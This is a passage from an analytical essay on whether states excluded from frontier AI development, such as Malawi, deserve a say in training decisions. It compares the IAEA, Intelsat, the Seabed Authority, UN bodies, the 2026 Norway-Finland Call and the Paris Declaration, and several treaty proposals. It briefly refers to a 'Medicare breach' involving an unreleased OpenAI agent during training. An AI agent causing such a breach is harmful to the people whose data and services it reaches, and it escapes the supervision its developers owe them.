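A world authority that licensed every training run would control an enormously valuable technology. No electorate could remove its officials, and a developer it treated unfairly would have nowhere else to go. Kant feared that a single world government would become a soulless despotism, and an authority over AI might acquire much of a government's power.

Ball gives more ordinary reasons for distrust, although he is writing about a single regulator inside the United States. He asks why people who value competition accept a monopoly in regulation. Regulators get much of their information from the companies they supervise, and tend to defer to them. Doctors, lawyers and media companies might press a regulator to hold back AI that competed with them, and a single office would give them all one place to do it. Governments also neglect their regulators. In 2025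 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip rules, was short of money and using outdated computer systems, even though both parties supported its work.

A global regulator would have these problems and others. Governments that imprison their critics would help choose its staff, and the state that hosted or financed it could gain too much influence. WAICO's rules don't limit how much of its funding can come from one donor, so this worry is realistic.

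This is a good case against giving one body the power to approve or forbid training everywhere. But two governments and about a dozen companies hold that power now, and outsiders can't remove them either. Someone who distrusts concentrated power should want more people to be able to see and challenge what those governments and companies do.

Ball's own proposal goes some way in this direction. He would have government-authorised private bodies compete to certify developers. The safeguards he wants to encourage include telling the public about a model's risks and letting government run security tests before release. He also thinks developers must help to prevent serious harm to people who neither built nor used their systems. Patients in a Nairobi hospital are such people, and distrust of a central regulator is no reason to keep them or their government uninformed. An office that only passes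 on warnings has little power to abuse, but a body that voted on minimum testing standards would have more, so the worry about trust is a reason to keep that body's agenda narrow.

### Advice to adopt AI instead

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers don't control whether or how anyone builds frontier AI, and should concentrate instead on adapting it to their own governments and economies, a race in which they can compete and even lead. (Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Ball has advised the White House on AI.) The questions these countries need to answer include how to guarantee lasting access to foreign models, which bottleneck in the AI economy they could occupy, and how to support citizens when income moves from workers to owners and from their own economy to the countries where companies build AI. *The Race Worth Winning*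 warns against waiting for a home-grown solution that never arrives.

As strategy, much of this is sensible. A Canadian minister with a limited budget may well do more good by improving how hospitals use AI than by asking for a seat at OpenAI. But it doesn't answer a moral claim. If an employer underpays a worker, a friend may wisely tell her to train for a better job, but the employer still owes her the wages. Middle powers are complaining about their lack of control over how companies build AI. That lack of control would be a reason to dismiss the complaint only if giving them any say were impossible, and OpenAI could easily have sent its email to Australia a month earlier.

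Adoption may even strengthen a state's claim to share control over when the United States can withdraw a model. In the New Zealand example, better models made the country richer but also gave the United States more power over it, so a government that followed the advice would have more reason to want a share of that control.

Leicht sounded gloomier a few months later. Reed interviewed him on 19 June 2026, a week after the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Leicht thought middle powers should build their own frontier models together, but probably wouldn't. Failing that, he thought each country should look for something that would stay scarce once intelligence was abundant. Even then, the United States would have more leverage and a reason to learn to do without its partners.

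Forethought, a research group, has published a plan for middle powers to influence how AI is trained. They would keep as much economic and military strength as they could, then use it to insist that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. If this worked, a country such as the Netherlands would have bargained its way to a say in how developers train their models without showing that it was owed one.

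Malawi couldn't follow either plan. It has little to bargain with, and Leicht and Ball are advising countries with well-functioning economies and bureaucracies, which they contrast with the least developed nations. A moral claim may be the only way Malawi can ask for a say.

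## Institutions that could give excluded states a say

Malawi could have an excellent moral case for being consulted about a training run and still not be consulted if no institution is responsible for doing so. Setting up such an institution requires deciding who sits on it, which decisions it controls and how its members vote. Governments have already settled these questions for nuclear energy, communications satellites and deep-sea mining, which only a few countries could master at first.

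### Seats for capability and region

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. A Board of 35 governors makes most of its decisions. Each year the outgoing Board fills some of the seats, in practice 13, with the member states most advanced in nuclear technology. It picks ten from anywhere in the world, then one from each of the agency's eight regions that has no state among the ten. The full membership elects the other 22 from across the regions for two-year terms. Every governor has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions.

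These rules include states on two grounds. Every region has seats because nuclear accidents and weapons endanger them all, and the most advanced countries can count on a place because the agency needs their knowledge and cooperation. But deciding who is most advanced is partly political. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's capability seat to Egypt instead of apartheid South Africa, which had held the seat and had the continent's most developed nuclear industry.

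A seat on the Board can matter a great deal. In September 2005 the governors voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. Russia and China abstained, and neither could have blocked the decision alone. But the Board can't decide whether France builds a reactor. It oversees inspections and reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

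A similar agency for AI would give Kenya a chance to vote on what inspectors check and whether a state has broken the rules. It would matter a lot which states the inspectors visited. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect a data centre in Nairobi closely but would need the United States to agree before inspecting one in Texas.

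Inspecting AI also differs from inspecting nuclear programs, because enriching uranium takes a large plant and a long time, while a thief can copy a finished model in hours. Inspectors would do better to watch the chips that developers need for training, but they might still miss dangerous uses of existing models.

### Votes for investment

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, came closer to giving outsiders a say in development. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964. An American company, Comsat, held 61% of the original investment and managed the system, so the other members had little control at first.

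A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, and its vote on the board of governors to its investment. Groups of at least five small investors from the same region could share a seat, however little they had invested in total. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, an important decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

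Intelsat's governors decided which satellites to buy, what the satellites should be able to do and how much to charge for using them. Members other than the United States therefore had a real vote on what Intelsat built. They had that vote because they paid for the system and used it, not because they were poor or in danger.

But the United States needed partners for satellites in a way that it doesn't for AI. A telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations abroad. OpenAI can train a model in Texas without involving any foreign government. Intelsat also ran a single network for all its members, while AI companies compete to build the best model. And a say based on investment can end when the investors change their minds. In 2001 Intelsat's members turned it into a private company, and governments lost their votes on what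 it bought.

### Common ownership of the seabed

The minerals on the deep seabed belong to no state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they are the "common heritage of mankind", and the International Seabed Authority manages them on everyone's behalf. This is close to Barry's idea that all people have an equal claim to resources that nobody made.

Every member has one vote in the Authority's assembly, which elects a council of 36. Four seats go to large consumers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Six go to developing countries with particular interests, such as landlocked or very poor countries. The last 18 are spread across the world's regions.

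The council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any one interest group can block it. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each count as a group, and the developing countries elected for their particular interests or their region together count as a fourth. No single state has a veto, but three of the four investors can stop most decisions, and so can a majority of the developing countries.

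The rule is different when somebody applies to explore or mine. If the Authority's technical experts recommend a plan, the council has to approve it unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every group, vote against it. Two of the four investors could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members opposed. Under the same rule, members of an AI authority would find it very hard to stop training runs, but they would find it very easy if developers instead needed the same majorities to vote in favor before a run could start.

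The Authority's reason for including everyone is also hard to apply to AI, because engineers made Astra and investors paid for it, whereas nobody made the seabed minerals. The text that models learn from is more like a common resource, though it too has authors. States also agreed on the seabed rules before anyone had mined there commercially, but frontier companies already have products, customers and shareholders to protect.

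The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas that the Authority manages. Malawi's vote in the Authority's assembly gives it no say over a company that mines with an American permit. A vote in an AI authority would likewise give a country no say over AI development in a leading state that stayed out.

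### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

All states already have a place in one AI forum, the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote on 26 August 2025 to create it, along with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. No country, even one as dominant in AI as the United States, may have more than two nationals on the panel. The experts summarise research on the opportunities and risks of AI, but they may not prescribe policies, and their mandate excludes military uses. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

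By June the panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline. The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva the following month. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as a meeting of all 193 UN members, informed by the panel's first report.

The panel gives Malawi evidence that doesn't come from a company with a commercial interest. At the Dialogue, Malawi's ministers can object to what American or Chinese developers do, in front of both governments. Malawi has the same standing there as Germany, which fits Rawls's idea of equal peoples. But the Dialogue ends in a summary by its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. The Dialogue can't require a company to test a model or delay a release, and OpenAI doesn't have to reply to anything Malawi says.

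### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for something stronger. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
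2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

For a case like the Medicare breach, the second demand matters more than the first, because OpenAI had not released that agent as a product.

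States that are convened are consulted, but how useful this is depends on the threshold that triggers the meeting. If states met whenever a company planned a training run above a certain amount of computing power, they could object before training started. If they met only after a model had scored too high on a test, training would be over and they could discuss only the model's release. The Call sets no thresholds, is not binding and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

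The Call appeals mainly to risk. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country had signed because the dangers cross borders and effective safeguards therefore require international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

#### Who signed

The 22 names on the launch list represent 20 states and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The states include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 20 is a low-income country.

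The Call remained open to other leaders, but it is hard to establish how many have joined. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that on 22 September the Dutch government published a version with leaders or ministers from 21 countries. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still gave the number as 20 countries and the EU. Few states, if any, seem to have joined in those weeks.

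News reports conflict on whether France signed. It is not on the official launch list, and both Stanciuc and Hindustan Times name it among the absent countries. The United States, China and Britain were also absent. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have answered the Call directly. At the UN that week, Trump promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that the proposed institution closely resembles what he had in mind. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should soon agree on a global framework for AI, based on consensus. China's position is friendlier to excluded states, but if the framework's later decisions also required consensus, China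 could block any it disliked.

#### The declaration in Paris

France hosted a separate meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration mentions the Norwegian and Finnish Call as part of the groundwork, but this does not mean that France signed that Call.

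Frontier developers signed the declaration but not the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and, where appropriate, to support evaluation by independent experts. They also promised to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories want to promptly share information about serious incidents, and the governments among them recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders.

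Outsiders would mostly get information. The developers would still choose when to use their shutdown mechanisms, and the declaration sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Still, Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, now has a promise from two frontier developers that it can cite. Barry would recognise this as a claim based on an agreement, though a fairly vague one.

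### Four ways to go further

#### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national regulation. Developers would first have to notify their government before a very large training run, later submit a risk assessment as well, and eventually might need approval both to train and to release a model. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether national systems met common standards, and would promote research and wider access to AI. Under a companion agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

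The chip agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' list that have both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to make frontier models with less computing power or to spread training across many sites.

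This plan would give Malawi about the right kind of say if members voted on the common standards, because Malawi would then help make the rules that American officials had to apply before approving a run.

The United States probably would not follow such rules. The threat to withhold chips works well against Malaysia but hardly at all against the United States, where Nvidia is based, unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were also willing to cut off American companies. National regulation has also weakened in one respect since Belfield wrote. In January 2025, Trump revoked an executive order that required American developers to report very large training runs to their government.

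#### A project of the United States and its allies

Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI together at highly secure sites. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving training to large companies or to one state. The allies would take part directly in decisions about training because they had contributed to the project.

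How much say they got would depend on the voting rule. Suppose the project had ten members and used Intelsat's rule. The United States paid 70% of the cost, nine allies together paid 3% in equal shares, and a common fund financed by all ten members covered the other 27%.

The American share of that fund is far above Intelsat's 40% limit, whatever the exact split. The United States would therefore cast 40% of the votes, and each ally would cast about 6.7% if the allies had all paid the same amount.

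The United States and any four allies would then have the two-thirds needed to pass a decision, while all nine allies together would have only 60%. But under Intelsat's other route, a decision also passes if all but three governors support it, whatever their share of the votes, so any seven allies could overrule the United States. The United States would be unlikely to accept that while paying most of the bill. Without the second route, though, it could block any decision. Under either version, Malawi would have no seat unless somebody paid for one.

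#### A treaty against premature superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping the race altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, according to Belfield's figures. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use today's models.

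Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect that other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might join the council, but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They hope nearly every country will sign the treaty, and would use sanctions against those that don't.

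If the dangers are as great as they believe, this treaty would protect Malawians better than any of the other plans, but it would also give them the least say. Malawi would have to obey limits that two governments could change without asking it, and those governments would be coercing it in roughly Blake's sense. The best defence of this arrangement is that a slow council could let everyone die. That may justify giving the council emergency powers, but it seems a weaker reason for refusing even to consult states with no leverage on the ordinary rules.

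Scher and colleagues also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The leading states would therefore need the cooperation of countries such as France and Japan, which could ask for a seat in return.

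#### A joint project by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build a frontier model together by pooling computing power, data and researchers, much as European countries pooled their efforts in Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Computing power is the weak point. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the machines for it $20.6 billion. They think planned European data centres and careful research choices could bring the partners to the frontier, but that staying there would probably take much more money. The partners would still need American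 chips for some time.

If the project succeeded, its members would decide for themselves what to train, test and release. They would also depend less on Washington, which is the plan's rationale. But they would have no more say in what OpenAI trains, and another competitor might make the race more dangerous. Malawi would have a third set of developers to worry about unless the partners invited it to join.

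The table compares what each plan would probably give Canada, a middle power, and Malawi.

| Plan | Who decides | Canada's say | Malawi's say | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with chip controls | Member states, if they vote on standards | A vote on rules for training and release | The same, if it wins a seat | Exposure to risk |
| US-led allied project | The United States and paying allies | A vote on joint training runs | None | Contribution |
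| Treaty against superintelligence | The United States and China at first | A seat if it has enough leverage | None on the council | Exposure to risk, with seats for power |
| Middle-power project | The partner governments | A vote on the partners' own model | None unless invited | Dependence |

Of the four, only the agency offers Malawi much, and it depends most on the leading states' willingness to let others judge their rules.

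### Conditions on market access

Outsiders may not have to wait for that willingness. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Call because a world treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing their existing laws.

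The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies sell in the EU, wherever they trained them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries that regulated AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a good reason to join.

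Suppose a company expects to earn 100 units from a new model. Independent safety tests and a month's delay would cost it 6. The EU's market is worth 20 units, Australia's 2 and Malawi's 0.01. If the EU refuses to admit an untested model, the company will do the tests. If Australia alone refuses, the company will leave Australia. But four countries with markets like Australia's are worth 8 units together, so they can get the tests if they all refuse together. Malawi's participation wouldn't change the company's choice, but Malawi still benefits if the company tests the model once and publishes the results.

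Such conditions have serious limits. A company could release an untested model elsewhere and wait to enter the EU, and a criminal in a third country could then use it to attack a hospital in Nairobi or Berlin. To prevent this, the EU would have to admit only companies that test every model before releasing it anywhere. To prevent something like the Medicare breach, it would also have to ask how companies supervise their agents during training. The EU could set these stricter conditions, but they depart further from a state's ordinary authority over its own market, and the United States would resist them more. They would also do little about a developer that publishes its model's files for anyone to download.

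A government that closes its market to an AI company also loses access to the company's model. In the earlier example, New Zealand would lose 50 units in the first year if it switched to the best alternative. If the company valued New Zealand's business at less than that, it could easily dismiss the government's threat as a bluff. The countries with the most reason to fear dependence therefore tend to make the least credible threats.

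The US government may also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A country that relied on American chips would have reason to hesitate before refusing an American model. A large group of countries could withstand this pressure better, and some of them could retaliate. The Netherlands, for example, could delay export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines.

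Even if the leading states ignore their moral claim, excluded states can use leverage to get a say, as long as they act together and ask for something the leading states would rather grant than lose the excluded states' markets. Safety tests and prompt incident reports seem achievable, but a vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model doesn't, because the company and the US government would give up far more by granting it than most markets are worth to them.

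Malawi has almost no leverage of its own, however strong its claim to a say. But if a group of middle powers tells the United States that it may not endanger people without hearing them, the group would find it awkward to write tests for frontier AI without hearing Malawians. The group could give Malawi a vote on those tests without American approval, and would give up very little by doing so.
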